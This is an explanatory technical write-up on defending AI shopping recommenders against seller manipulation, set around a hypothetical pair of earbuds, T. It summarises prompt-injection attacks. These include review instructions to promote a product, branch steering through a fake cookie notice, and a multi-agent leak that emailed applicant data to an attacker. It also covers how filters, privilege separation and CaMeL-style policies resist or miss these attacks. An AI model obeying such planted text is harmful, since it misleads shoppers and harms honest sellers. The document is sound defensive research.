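Withholding tools from the reader is effective when the attacker wants the agent to take some action. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had all worked on a single GPT-5-mini agent. Separating the agents' access to tools cut the attack success rate to 0.31%, requiring structured messages between agents cut it to 14.18%, and using both cut it to zero. But the seller of T only needs the assistant to rank T higher, which doesn't require misusing a tool, so restricting what the reader can return matters more in a recommender.

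### The product-recommender case

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, one of which is a product recommender. The user names a category, such as toasters, and the system searches one online store and summarises the benefits and drawbacks of each product from its reviews. It can't buy anything. The main threat is a review containing an instruction to promote one product or discredit others. A user could also try to make the system write something that embarrasses the company, but the designs the researchers compare address only the threat from reviews.

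The simplest design puts all the raw reviews into one prompt. It requires nothing from the user but offers no protection, because a review of one toaster can contain an instruction to recommend a different one, and the model may follow it.

A more cautious design makes the model cite a review for every benefit and drawback. Users then have to read the citations and perhaps count them, since one drawback may rest on a single review and another on dozens. Citations also don't show why a product is missing from the list, so an attack that discredits a rival could go unnoticed. Attackers can study which passages the model cites and write reviews to match.

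Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a map-reduce design more secure. A separate model call reads each review and reports on fixed categories such as "good price" and "easy to use". The system then combines the reports and recommends the top products. An instruction in a review can at most make that review tick every category, which its writer could have achieved with ordinary praise. The design is less useful because someone has to choose the categories, and a shopper who knows little about the product may leave out an important one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking a model to propose categories first. They argue for these designs by analysis and give no measurements.

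The combining step can be ordinary software or another language model. Software that only does arithmetic cannot follow instructions. A language model is safe here only if the system checks every report before passing it to the model, for example by confirming that the report is a number.

Map-reduce produces a ranking but not the written overview that users wanted. In its résumé-screening case, the same paper suggests fixing this by having the planner write a sentence with blanks for the readers to fill in. For earbuds, the sentence might give T's battery life and how much it differs from the next product's. The planner controls the wording, but a reader can still be tricked into supplying a wrong number.

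### Two integers per review

Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent along these lines and measured it. They began with a weakness of the dual LLM pattern: a planner that can't see what the reader found can't base a decision on it. They therefore let the reader pass on four types of data, none of which can hold a sentence of the attacker's choosing:

- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- true-or-false values
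- choices from a list that the developer has checked in advance

The reader can return several values at once, but the system limits the length of any list because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message.

When the shopping agent opens a product page, the reader gives each review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is to the product. The agent takes the median of each score and the number of reviews, and uses these figures with the rest of the page to decide what to do.

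The test used WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products copied from real listings. Each of 500 instructions asked for a product with certain attributes and a price limit. WebShop has no reviews, so GPT-4o wrote them. The agents also ran on GPT-4o. An instruction counted as completed if the agent earned full marks in three of five runs. Jacob and colleagues then added text to one review of the right product, telling the agent to leave the page and buy something else. They counted the attack as successful if an agent that normally chose the product opened its page and then chose another, again in three of five runs.

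The attack success rate was 31.7% for an ordinary agent and 0% for the separated one. Their task success rates were 21.8% and 22.4% respectively, a difference of three instructions out of 500.

The zero attack success rate is convincing even though the test used only one attack text. The agent that makes the decision never receives the reviews, so rewording the injected instruction can't help the attacker. The task success figures are weaker evidence that the design doesn't hurt performance. WebShop's shopping instructions concern attributes and prices, and the reviews were added later, so the agent probably needed little from them.

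The loss was much larger when the task depended on free text. Jacob and colleagues also built an agent that fixes software bugs from written reports, and separation cut its success rate from 68.3% to 45.0%. An agent that schedules meetings succeeded 90% of the time before separation and 91% after, because a proposed time fits easily into a fixed list.

The shopping agent still reads the product description as free text, because Jacob and colleagues treated only the reviews as untrusted. In a marketplace where merchants write their own descriptions, the seller of T could put the instruction there, so the reader has to handle the description too.

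With *Twin Agent*, an overlapping team (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) later tried to recover some of the lost usefulness. They argue that fixed data types require too much engineering for each task and often leave out what the planner needs. Their reader instead sends short written hints about the next step, and the system limits the hints' length and scans them for instructions. The defense relies on their observation that attacks on the newest models tend to need long texts. It suits recommenders poorly, because a short hint naming the product to choose may be all the attacker needs.

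### What happens to item T

For item T, a developer could divide the text as follows.

| Field | Restricted form | What the planner no longer sees | What the seller can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Number from the shop's own records | Nothing of use | Change the real price |
| Title | Catalogue number | Brand and wording | Choose words that affect the retriever |
| Noise cancelling, codec, water resistance | True or false, or a choice from a fixed list | How well the feature works | Claim a feature that T lacks |
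| Battery life | Whole number of hours, from 0 to 60 | Volume and settings in the test | Give a false figure |
| Rest of the description | Text that the system shows the shopper but not the planner | Comfort, design, anything unusual | Persuade the shopper directly |
| Each review | Support and relevance, from 0 to 10 | The reviewer's reasons | Submit four reviews that score 10 and 10 |
| Web page | The same product facts, if the system uses the page at all | Everything else | Repeat the false claims |

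Suppose the reader gives each review a support score of twice its stars. Of T's 16 honest reviews, four then score 4, eight score 6 and four score 8. The seller's four 5-star reviews score 10 each. They raise the average from 6.0 to 6.8 but leave the median at 6, so the way the system combines the scores also matters.

Adding an instruction to one of those reviews gains the seller nothing. Even if the reader follows it completely, the review can score no higher than 10 and 10, which its praise would have gotten it anyway. This holds only if the reader processes each review separately. If it read all 20 together, an instruction in one could change the scores of the other 19.

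The same limit should block the reverse attack through a rival's reviews. The planner never receives the instruction, so it can't penalize the brand for it. The reader might give the suspicious review a zero, but that would be only one of many scores. Neither paper tested this.

Reading each of the 210 texts separately doesn't have to slow the request. These scores don't depend on what the shopper asked, so the shop can compute them when a review or description is posted. It couldn't do this if a model invented new categories for each request.

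Free text also contains information that no developer planned for. An honest 3-star reviewer might say that T hurts after an hour if you wear glasses. The score of 6 doesn't convey this to the planner, so a shopper with glasses may get the wrong recommendation. The developer can add a field for comfort complaints, but only after thinking of the problem.

A field can have a safe type and still give the attacker too much influence. Suppose the reader must return true or false for whether T is the best product in its class. A planted instruction could change the answer to true, and the ranking might depend on that answer. Facts such as battery life are a better choice, because the planner still has to weigh them and the system can compare them with other sources.

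Restricted types don't ensure that those facts are true. Suppose T really runs for 20 hours and its description says 40. The reader correctly extracts 40, a whole number in the permitted range. A limit of 60 would catch a claim of 400 hours but not this one. If a shopper asks for the longest battery life among earbuds with a median support score of at least 6, and the best rival runs for 32 hours, T comes first. No text has given the system an order, and every part has worked as designed. Jacob and colleagues list misinformation among the attacks that their method doesn't prevent.

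### CaMeL and purchases

If the assistant can also buy things, false text can cost the user money. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines privilege separation with a record of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
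2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the reader extracts it. The interpreter stores it as a variable that the planner can't see.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

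For a purchase, the policy could require that the delivery address come from the user's account and the amount from the shop's records. If T's web page supplied a different address, the label would show that it came from the page, and the interpreter would block the order.

CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before anything runs. In its labelling, a value computed from several others takes the least trusted label among them. One of its rules for payments is

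Always( send_money ⇒ not ( recipient_tainted or amount_tainted ) )

which means that no path through the program may send money if untrusted text has influenced the recipient or the amount. Checking in advance avoids the expense of running a long plan that the policy would stop at the last step.

Such rules work well for addresses and amounts, but not for the choice of product, because a recommendation is supposed to depend on reviews and descriptions, which outsiders write. A policy can't block T just because outsiders' text influenced the choice without also blocking honest recommendations.

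*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can supply false information that makes the program take one of its existing branches. In the paper's example, an advertisement was made to look like a cookie notice. The agent's plan included closing such notices, so it clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A program that buys the earbuds with the longest battery life is vulnerable to the same attack, since T's false battery figure makes the program choose T.

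*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks the origin of sensitive values, such as the product in an order, without fixing the agent's steps in advance. A model reads only trusted input, chiefly the user's request, and decides which sources may supply each value. These can be the request itself, an authenticated source that the user named, or the user's own protected records. Software then checks that the value appears in one of them. This suits a request to reorder last year's earbuds, because the order history identifies the product. It helps less when the user asks for a recommendation, since neither the request nor the records name a product. *ROPE*'s scope also excludes attacks that only mislead the user through the agent's answer, which is how most attacks on a recommender would do harm.

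Within that scope, the method works well. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a GPT-4o-mini agent on 20 shopping tasks, using a program that rewrote the planted text based on how often it succeeded. The attacks worked 40.6% of the time with no defence and 4.4% with *ROPE*. The agent completed 35% of its ordinary tasks in both cases.

*AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. In another set of tasks, a standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as a recipient, and 87.5% when the user let outside text determine the action. A request for "good earbuds" resembles the middle group, because the action is clear but the product isn't specified.

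CaMeL resisted *AutoDojo*'s attacks even better, with attack success rates between 0% and 1.8% on five models. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed, from 66.7% to 26.3% on GPT-4o-mini and from 77.2% to 52.6% on the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

Planning everything in advance is hardest when the agent learns what to do along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks of this kind, a third of them about shopping. For instance, a checkout page might ask the agent to log in first, and the agent has to do so to finish the task. With CaMeL, agents completed none of the tasks on any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but that is easy to achieve when the agent completes no tasks. Ranking a fixed list of ten earbuds is more predictable than these tasks,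 so a recommender that doesn't place orders should lose less performance.

The protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put a summary of the results into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the details to the attacker. A shopping assistant that passes its research to a separate buying agent could fail in the same way. The paper's remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On its benchmark, the attack success rate was 0.0% with this remedy, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 12.9% without CaMeL.

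Payment systems add a further check at purchase, but only after the product has been chosen. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what the user has authorised in cryptographically signed mandates. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) attacked the protocol and found that text in product descriptions could still influence the ranking that led to the order. If T ranked first because of its false battery figure, the user would sign a valid order for the wrong earbuds.

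## Filtering retrieved items for signs of manipulation

A system that accepts only numbers lets through T's false battery life of 40 hours, because 40 is a valid number. A filter works earlier, checking each retrieved text before the ranking model reads it. It removes or marks text with traces that manipulation tends to leave, such as improbable wording or several reviews that closely resemble one another. The filter estimates whether text looks planted but doesn't check whether T really runs for 40 hours, and honest text can show all the same traces.

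The filters that use the least compute need one pass of a small language model over each text, or embeddings that the retriever may already have computed. Those that use the most call a large model for every text. An operator can run most of them once, when a merchant or reviewer posts the text. Clustering has to wait for the request, because it compares the texts that the retriever returned together.

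### Perplexity and odd words

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, give the standard formula:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1)) )

Here x_1 to x_N are the tokens of the text, and p is the probability the model gives each token, given the ones before it. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. If a seller replaces one of the tokens with probability 1/4 with a misspelling with probability 1/1,024, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 16. A filter with a threshold of 10 would flag the altered text. In a text of 100 tokens that otherwise has a perplexity of 4, the same change raises the perplexity only to about 4.2. Some filters therefore compute perplexity over short windows of text.

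Yang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on product titles from Amazon and business names from Yelp. They set its threshold to flag fewer than 1% of honest texts. The filter's recall, the share of manipulated texts that it flagged, was 0.02 on Amazon and 0.01 on Yelp. Its false-positive rate was about 0.01 on both, so on Yelp it flagged manipulated and honest names about equally often.

Product titles are hard to predict even when nobody has tampered with them. One genuine guitar title in the Amazon data lists a size, several abbreviations, an amplifier's wattage and a set of accessories. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a detector for manipulated rankings, combines perplexity with two other scores. Its developers chose all three thresholds together to catch as many attacks as possible with at most 1% false positives, which put the perplexity threshold at 20,000. A model choosing at random among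 20,000 equally likely tokens would have that perplexity. A fluent sales pitch has far lower perplexity, so this threshold alone would not catch it.

A perplexity filter has difficulty detecting fluent attacks. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexity ranges of honest and planted passages overlapped considerably, although earlier researchers had reported a clear difference. Attackers can also compute perplexity themselves, and Hao and colleagues suggest it as one way for VirusCascade to choose descriptions that read like ordinary product copy.

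ONION, a filter designed to remove hidden trigger words, deletes each word in turn and recomputes the text's perplexity. If deleting a word lowers the perplexity by more than a set amount, ONION removes that word permanently. In the four-token example, deleting the misspelling brings the perplexity from 16 back to 4, while deleting any other token raises it. A 100-word description requires 101 perplexity calculations, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

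This approach suits stray symbols and inserted nonsense. It is less useful when the attacker has replaced a word, because deleting the replacement doesn't restore the original. One attack in the Amazon data changed "Size" to "Waist" in the guitar's title, and removing "Waist" would still leave "Size" missing. Honest listings also depend on words that a language model can't predict. In an earbud description, the most surprising word may be the name of a codec or "IPX4", a water-resistance grade, and a shopper may need that information.

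### Clusters of similar texts

A seller who plants several texts writes them all for the same purpose and often generates them with the same model, so the texts' embeddings tend to lie close together. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checked this in 900 cases where attackers had planted texts to mislead a question-answering system. In 896 of them, the planted texts were closer to one another than to the legitimate ones.

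TrustRAG uses this pattern in two stages. The first splits the retrieved texts into two groups with k-means, which assigns each text to the group with the nearest centre. It then removes any group whose texts are too similar, using thresholds of 0.85 for the cosine similarity of their embeddings and 0.25 for ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In the second stage, a language model generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining texts, discards those that conflict or contain instructions, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

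The first stage needs at least two planted texts to work well. When Zhou and colleagues planted two among every five retrieved texts, its F1 score was between 0.67 and 0.90, depending on the data and the embedding model. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). With one planted text in five, the score fell to between 0.02 and 0.10. The drop is partly deliberate, since a lone planted text usually ends up in a group with honest ones, and the ROUGE-L check keeps the filter from removing the whole group. But one text can be enough to mislead a recommender. By altering a single web page per product, Luo and Chen got models to recommend an invented brand in up to 27% of cases.

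TrustRAG relies on its second stage to catch a lone planted text, and that stage did well on general-knowledge questions. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, when one text in five was planted, attacks succeeded 73% of the time without a defence, 50% after the first stage, and 9% after both. The full procedure took about twice as long as an undefended system.

The second stage relies on what the language model learned in training, which is much less useful for products than for facts such as who wrote a famous novel. It can't include the battery life of earbuds released after training, for example. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that no model could have learned beforehand. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved texts, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. A newly launched product with a few reviews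 presents much the same problem. Even on the general-knowledge questions, the first stage alone discarded between 12% and 33% of legitimate texts when there were no planted ones.

GuardRAG is a newer clustering filter that tries to remove less. It retrieves ten texts rather than five and drops near-identical copies. It then groups the rest with a distance limit that it recalculates for each query, and considers only groups of three or more. Each of these groups gets a suspicion score:

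S = cos(q, μ) · log(n + 1) · 1/(σ + ε)

where q is the embedding of the query, μ is the average embedding of the group, n is the number of texts in it, σ is their average distance from μ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A group scores high if it is close to the query, large and compact. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and keeps everything else. With three planted texts among ten, it cut the attack success rate on one set of questions from 74% to 3%.

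In a shop, this filter could remove honest reviews. Suppose it runs on T's reviews. The seller's four reviews form a group with a similarity to the query of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2, so S = 0.8 × 1.61 × 5, or 6.4. A looser group of eight honest reviews has a similarity of 0.7 and a spread of 0.5, so it scores 3.1. The filter correctly removes the seller's reviews. Now suppose that six honest buyers have each written a few words about a good fit, with a similarity of 0.7 and a spread of 0.15. Their reviews score 9.1, so the filter removes them and keeps the seller's. Because there is no minimum score, the filter removes a group whenever the retrieved texts include a group of three or more, whether or not anyone has planted anything.

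Jiao and colleagues tested for this error by adding honest paraphrases of correct passages. GuardRAG then removed 35.6% of honest texts, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on the original passages. Near-identical copies did not cause this harm, because the filter had already reduced them to one. Buyers of the same earbuds mostly paraphrase one another, so a recommender would face honest paraphrases all the time. Clustering also becomes less effective if the attacker varies the texts. An attacker who used the filter's output to choose dissimilar texts succeeded 23% of the time.

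### Trained classifiers and language-model judges

A fine-tuned classifier learns to detect traces of manipulation from examples that people have labelled as honest or manipulated. These traces can be any pattern that separates the two, including superlatives, odd punctuation or frequent use of certain adjectives. The classifier does not explain its verdicts. *WARD* (2026), a guard model for agents that browse the web, is one such classifier. A language-model judge instead receives a description of the task and decides whether a text is manipulative. It can recognise a sales trick expressed in new words, but it may also flag honest merchants' sales copy.

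Yang and colleagues compared both kinds with GuardAgent, their own judge. They used 10,620 musical instruments on Amazon and 1,318 businesses on Yelp, and altered titles and names with six published attacks. Two attacks introduced typing errors or punctuation, two replaced words with similar ones, one appended positive words, and one had a chatbot rewrite the whole title. They kept only the alterations that got an item recommended to more users. The classifier was RoBERTa, a small language model they fine-tuned on the labelled examples.

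| Detector | Amazon: recall | Amazon: false-positive rate | Amazon: F1 | Yelp: recall | Yelp: false-positive rate | Yelp: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Judge, task description only | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Judge with fixed rules | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
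| Judge with similar labelled examples | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| GuardAgent | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A judge given only a task description missed most of the manipulated texts. On Yelp, labelled examples helped the judge much more than fixed rules did, probably because the examples show what an ordinary business name looks like. On Amazon, RoBERTa and the judge with fixed rules each flagged 8% of unmanipulated titles.

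### GuardAgent

GuardAgent combines rules with examples and revises the rules when it makes mistakes. It learns as follows:

1. A language model writes a first set of rules about common tricks, such as exaggerated claims and false urgency.
2. The judge sees an original text and its manipulated version, and uses the rules to decide which is which. It also explains its choice.
3. The system tells the judge the right answer. If the judge was wrong, the case goes into a buffer.
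4. After three mistakes, GPT-5 reviews them together. For each pair, it works out what made the honest text look suspicious and what the judge overlooked in the manipulated one. It then looks for patterns across the three pairs and revises the rules, adding a new one only if changing an old one isn't enough.
5. The system stores the revised rules, together with the labelled examples.

When a new text arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar examples. GPT-5 reads them with the current rules and returns a verdict on the new text, with its reasons.

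The system needed to review its mistakes in batches, apparently because a rule that corrects one error can cause several others. When it revised its rules after each mistake, F1 fell to 0.79 on Amazon and 0.64 on Yelp, worse than using the examples without any learned rules.

GuardAgent detected typing errors and openly promotional rewrites well, but did worse on word-level changes. A synonym in a title usually looks like a merchant's own wording, and business names on Yelp vary so much that almost any word seems plausible. The test texts also came from the same six attacks as the training texts, with different target items, so the scores measure how well GuardAgent recognises new examples of attacks it was trained on.

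Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent on DrunkAgent, a new kind of attack that was not among the six used in training. GuardAgent detected 100% of the manipulated descriptions with hardly any false positives. But the sample of DrunkAgent text in their paper is very easy to spot, because it contains long rows of exclamation marks, capitalised headings between hash signs, commands to ignore other instructions, and a claim that the product deserves the top ranking. GuardAgent's explanation of its verdict cites the punctuation, the headings and the ranking claim. A short list of fixed patterns could probably have caught the same text with very little computation. The result is good evidence that the learned rules carry over to blunt attacks, but weak evidence about how well they detect descriptions written to look ordinary.

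GuardAgent also learns from correct labels, which a shop rarely has. The researchers knew which titles were manipulated because they had altered them. A shop knows only about manipulation that someone has found, often weeks later. If it records undetected manipulation as honest, the judge will retrieve those texts as examples of honest writing and become more likely to accept similar ones. Yang and colleagues list robustness under weaker supervision as future work.

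### Other users' purchases as evidence

The detectors described so far examine wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) introduces RETURN, which examines the user's history instead. A seller can attract clicks with a misleading picture or title, and those clicks enter the histories from which the recommender infers people's tastes. RETURN looks for items in a user's history that other users seldom combine with the rest of it.

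It first counts how often each pair of items appears in other users' histories, with separate counts for items that are next to each other, two places apart, and so on. Phones and phone cases, for example, often appear together, while phones and furniture seldom do. Each item i in the user's history then gets the score

A(i) = Σ_j [ count(i, j) / Σ_z count(i, z) ]

where j runs over the other items in this history, z runs over the whole catalogue, and each count uses the distance between i and j. RETURN deletes suspect items with a score of zero. It replaces those with low scores by items that other users combine with the rest of the history, since deleting too much would leave the recommender with little to go on.

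Nobody knows in advance how many items are suspect, so RETURN makes ten cleaned versions of the history, usually treating three or four items in each, and combines the resulting recommendations by vote. On the music data, this took 0.86 seconds per recommendation, compared with about 0.3 seconds for the simplest defences.

Ning and colleagues tested it on P5, a recommender that represents items as numbers. The attack inserted three items into each user's history, chosen to make the recommendations as bad as possible. These are the resulting hit rates in the top five:

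| Data | Clean history | Attacked | Attacked, with RETURN | Clean, with RETURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.212 | 0.065 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| LastFM (music) | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| Taobao (shopping) | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.101 |

RETURN recovered about half of the loss on each dataset. It also harmed users who were not attacked, by more than the paper's phrase "little impact" suggests. On MovieLens, it gained 0.074 for each attacked user and lost 0.044 for each of the others, so more than 37% of users would have to be under attack before the average improved. The threshold is 18% on LastFM. It would be 61% on Taobao, but RETURN's results on clean Taobao histories are doubtful. They are worse than its results on attacked histories, and identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for attacked histories when RETURN runs without voting, so they may be a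 copying error.

A much simpler defence, deleting the three items with the highest perplexity, did nearly as well on MovieLens, with a hit rate of 0.130, but reached only 0.094 on Taobao. Perplexity may work better on histories than on titles because a film that doesn't fit a history stands out more than an unusual word in a product name. Telling the model to disregard noise in the history didn't help.

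Honest users also buy things that don't fit, so a gift, a new hobby or a shared account can look just like a planted click. An item so new that nobody has bought it with anything else scores zero. The method tolerates random errors in its reference data, and adding noise to the reference histories did not lower the hit rate on LastFM. A seller with many accounts could do more harm by deliberately buying the target together with popular items. RETURN doesn't examine T's description or reviews, so it can complement the text filters but not replace them.

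### How often a flag is right

On Amazon, 97% of GuardAgent's flags were correct. That figure depends on a test set in which half of the texts were manipulated. If π is the share of manipulated texts, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / ( πR + (1 − π)F )

Suppose a shop has 10,000 listings, of which 1% are manipulated. With a recall of 0.88, GuardAgent flags 88 of the 100 manipulated listings. With a false-positive rate of 0.03, it also flags 297 of the other 9,900. Only 88 of the 385 flags are correct, or about 23%. F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.36 because so few of the listings are manipulated.

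| Share of listings manipulated | Flags that are right at the Amazon rates (recall 0.88, false positives 0.03) | Flags that are right at the Yelp rates (recall 0.68, false positives 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 77% | 88% |
| 1% | 23% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% |

When manipulation is rare, almost all errors are honest listings flagged by mistake, so flags are more reliable at the Yelp rates despite the lower recall. If 1% of listings are manipulated and recall is 0.88, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes many honest texts. *SCI-Defense* used 5,754, and a detector with that rate would flag about six of them.

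Attackers' texts may make up a larger share of the retrieved texts than of the whole catalogue, because attackers write them so that the retriever will pick them. In the earbud request, the seller wrote 2.4% of the texts, so about 42% of a detector's flags would be correct at the Amazon rates.

An operator could save money by running a cheap filter first and sending only the items it flags to an expensive judge. This works only if the filter has high recall. The perplexity filter would have left 98% of the manipulated Amazon titles unflagged, so they would never have reached the judge.

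### What to do with a flagged text

Since most flags may be wrong, the response matters as much as the detector.

| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the sentence | Removes the suspicious passage but keeps any false claims elsewhere in the text | The item loses one fact or opinion |
| Drop the document | Also removes claims that the filter missed | The item loses honest evidence |
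| Lower the item's rank | Deters the seller, if the seller wrote the text | An honest seller loses sales |
| Send it to review | A person can look at the account and its history | Honest text waits, and the review costs money |

Removing only the manipulated sentence does the least damage, but the filter must first identify that sentence. ONION and a judge that gives its reasons can do this, while clustering and classifiers that score the whole text cannot. Removing the whole document is simpler, but Paeng's trials showed that removing an altered review can also remove genuine support for a product.

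For reviews, mistakes of this kind do fairly little harm. T's 16 honest reviews average 3.0 stars, and the seller's four raise the average to 3.4. A filter that removes three of those four lowers it to 3.1. If the filter removes all four and also two honest 4-star reviews that sound too enthusiastic, the average is 2.9. Both results are closer to the honest average than 3.4 is. Removing honest reviews could still add up across a catalogue, because a filter that flags enthusiasm as manipulation will mostly remove praise, and the products people love would lose the most.

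Dropping T's description would have a larger effect. The planner would have no data on T's battery life, codec or water resistance, and might leave T out of any comparison that needs those specifications. The shop could avoid this by taking them from its own records or an earlier version of the page.

Lowering a product's rank whenever one of its texts is flagged magnifies the detector's errors. Each of the ten earbuds has 21 texts. If the false-positive rate is 3% and errors are independent, a completely honest product has a 1 − 0.97^21, or 47%, chance of being penalized. Rivals could also trigger the penalty on purpose. It therefore makes sense only for text that the merchant alone can edit, and only after someone has confirmed the manipulation.

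Yang and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences. In a shop with a million listings, the same rates would produce 38,500 flags, 29,700 of them on honest listings. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about 1,280 hours. The operator could start with flagged items that have recently risen in the rankings, where a successful attack would already be doing harm. The system also needs a way to handle flagged texts awaiting review, and hiding them all would amount to dropping the documents.

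Counting flags doesn't show how much these responses harm honest sellers. SCI-Defense suggests better measures for defences that change listings: the share of honest listings the defence alters, the share it pushes out of the top three, and the average change in honest items' ranks. A filter that deletes an unnecessary sentence from many honest listings would do badly on the first measure but could do well on the other two.

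The system's response can also depend on which sign of manipulation it finds. A sentence that gives orders to an AI is of no use to a shopper, so the system can delete it immediately. Superlatives, unusual words and similarity to other reviews are common in honest text, so on their own they justify only adding the text to the review queue.

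## Weighting sources by credibility

The seller of T can get past a filter by writing plainly, because a review that says the battery lasts 40 hours reads the same whether or not it is true. A recommender can also consider who wrote the text and give less weight to doubtful sources. Several signals can go into the weight, but a determined seller can fake most of them.

| Signal | Why it matters | What the seller of T can do |
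|---|---|---|
| Type of source | A test laboratory usually checks more than a forum user | Make the web page look like an independent buyer's guide |
| Verified purchase | The reviewer has probably handled the product | Buy T through other accounts and refund the money |
| Account age | A seller can't create an old account overnight | Buy old accounts |
| Past accuracy | A source that was right before is more likely to be right now | Tell the truth about other products first |
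| Interest in the sale | The writer may gain if shoppers believe the text | Hide the connection |
| Independence | Four copies of a claim are no better than one | Reword the copies |

A source's weight should also depend on the claim. The seller knows T's colours better than anyone and has no reason to lie about them, but profits from an inflated battery figure.

### From signals to odds

The likelihood ratio (LR) measures how much a text should change the system's belief in a claim. It is the probability of seeing the text if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose an honest reviewer would report 40 hours with probability a if T's battery lasts that long and b if it doesn't, while a reviewer working for the seller would report it either way. If h is the probability that the reviewer is honest, then

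LR = ( h·a + 1 − h ) / ( h·b + 1 − h )

With a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, a reviewer who is certainly honest has a ratio of 3. A one-in-five chance that the reviewer works for the seller lowers it to 2, and an even chance lowers it to 1.4. A reviewer who certainly works for the seller has a ratio of 1, so the review carries no information. Verified purchase, account age and past accuracy can help estimate h.

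The system then adds up the texts:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + Σ w_i · log(LR_i)

Here w_i measures how independent text i is of the others. A text gets 1 if no other text comes from the same person, and each of n texts from the same person gets 1/n. Odds of O to 1 correspond to a probability of O/(O + 1).

Suppose the system starts with even odds that T's battery lasts 40 hours, and the seller's four reviews all say it does, each with a ratio of 2. If the system counts the reviews as coming from four independent people, the odds rise to 2^4, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If it counts them as coming from one person, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. If it can't tell which is true and sets each w to 1/2, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.

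The choice matters even more when honest reviewers disagree with the planted reviews. Suppose three of T's honest reviewers report about 20 hours, each with a ratio of 1/2. The probability that the battery lasts 40 hours is then 67% if the planted reviews count as four people, but 20% if they count as one. Grouping honest reviewers by mistake also distorts the estimate. If the system treats the three honest reviewers as one person too, the probability rises from 20% to 50%.

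### Leaving the weighing to the model

Language models already favour some kinds of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and attributed each version to an invented source. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. When two sources were of the same type, all the models tended to prefer the more popular one.

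Repetition reversed these preferences. All 13 models chose a social media user's claim over a government agency's when the user's claim appeared twice, but they still chose the agency's when two users supported the opposing claim and it appeared only once. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it, which would help a seller who posts the same claim four times. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning one small model and giving it such a prompt reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

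Newer models vary widely in how much a source's record affects which claim they choose. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) presented models with two sources that disagreed, one of which had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it would choose. Then they swapped the records. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source, and its choice always followed the swap. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. For Claude Opus 4.7, the swap shifted choices by 33 percentage points.

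An explicit rule for weighing evidence raised this effect by 39 and 47 points in two other Qwen models, to about 65 points in each, but barely changed it in a smaller one. A model that can describe a reviewer's record correctly may still not use it, so an operator who supplies the record has to test whether it changes the ranking.

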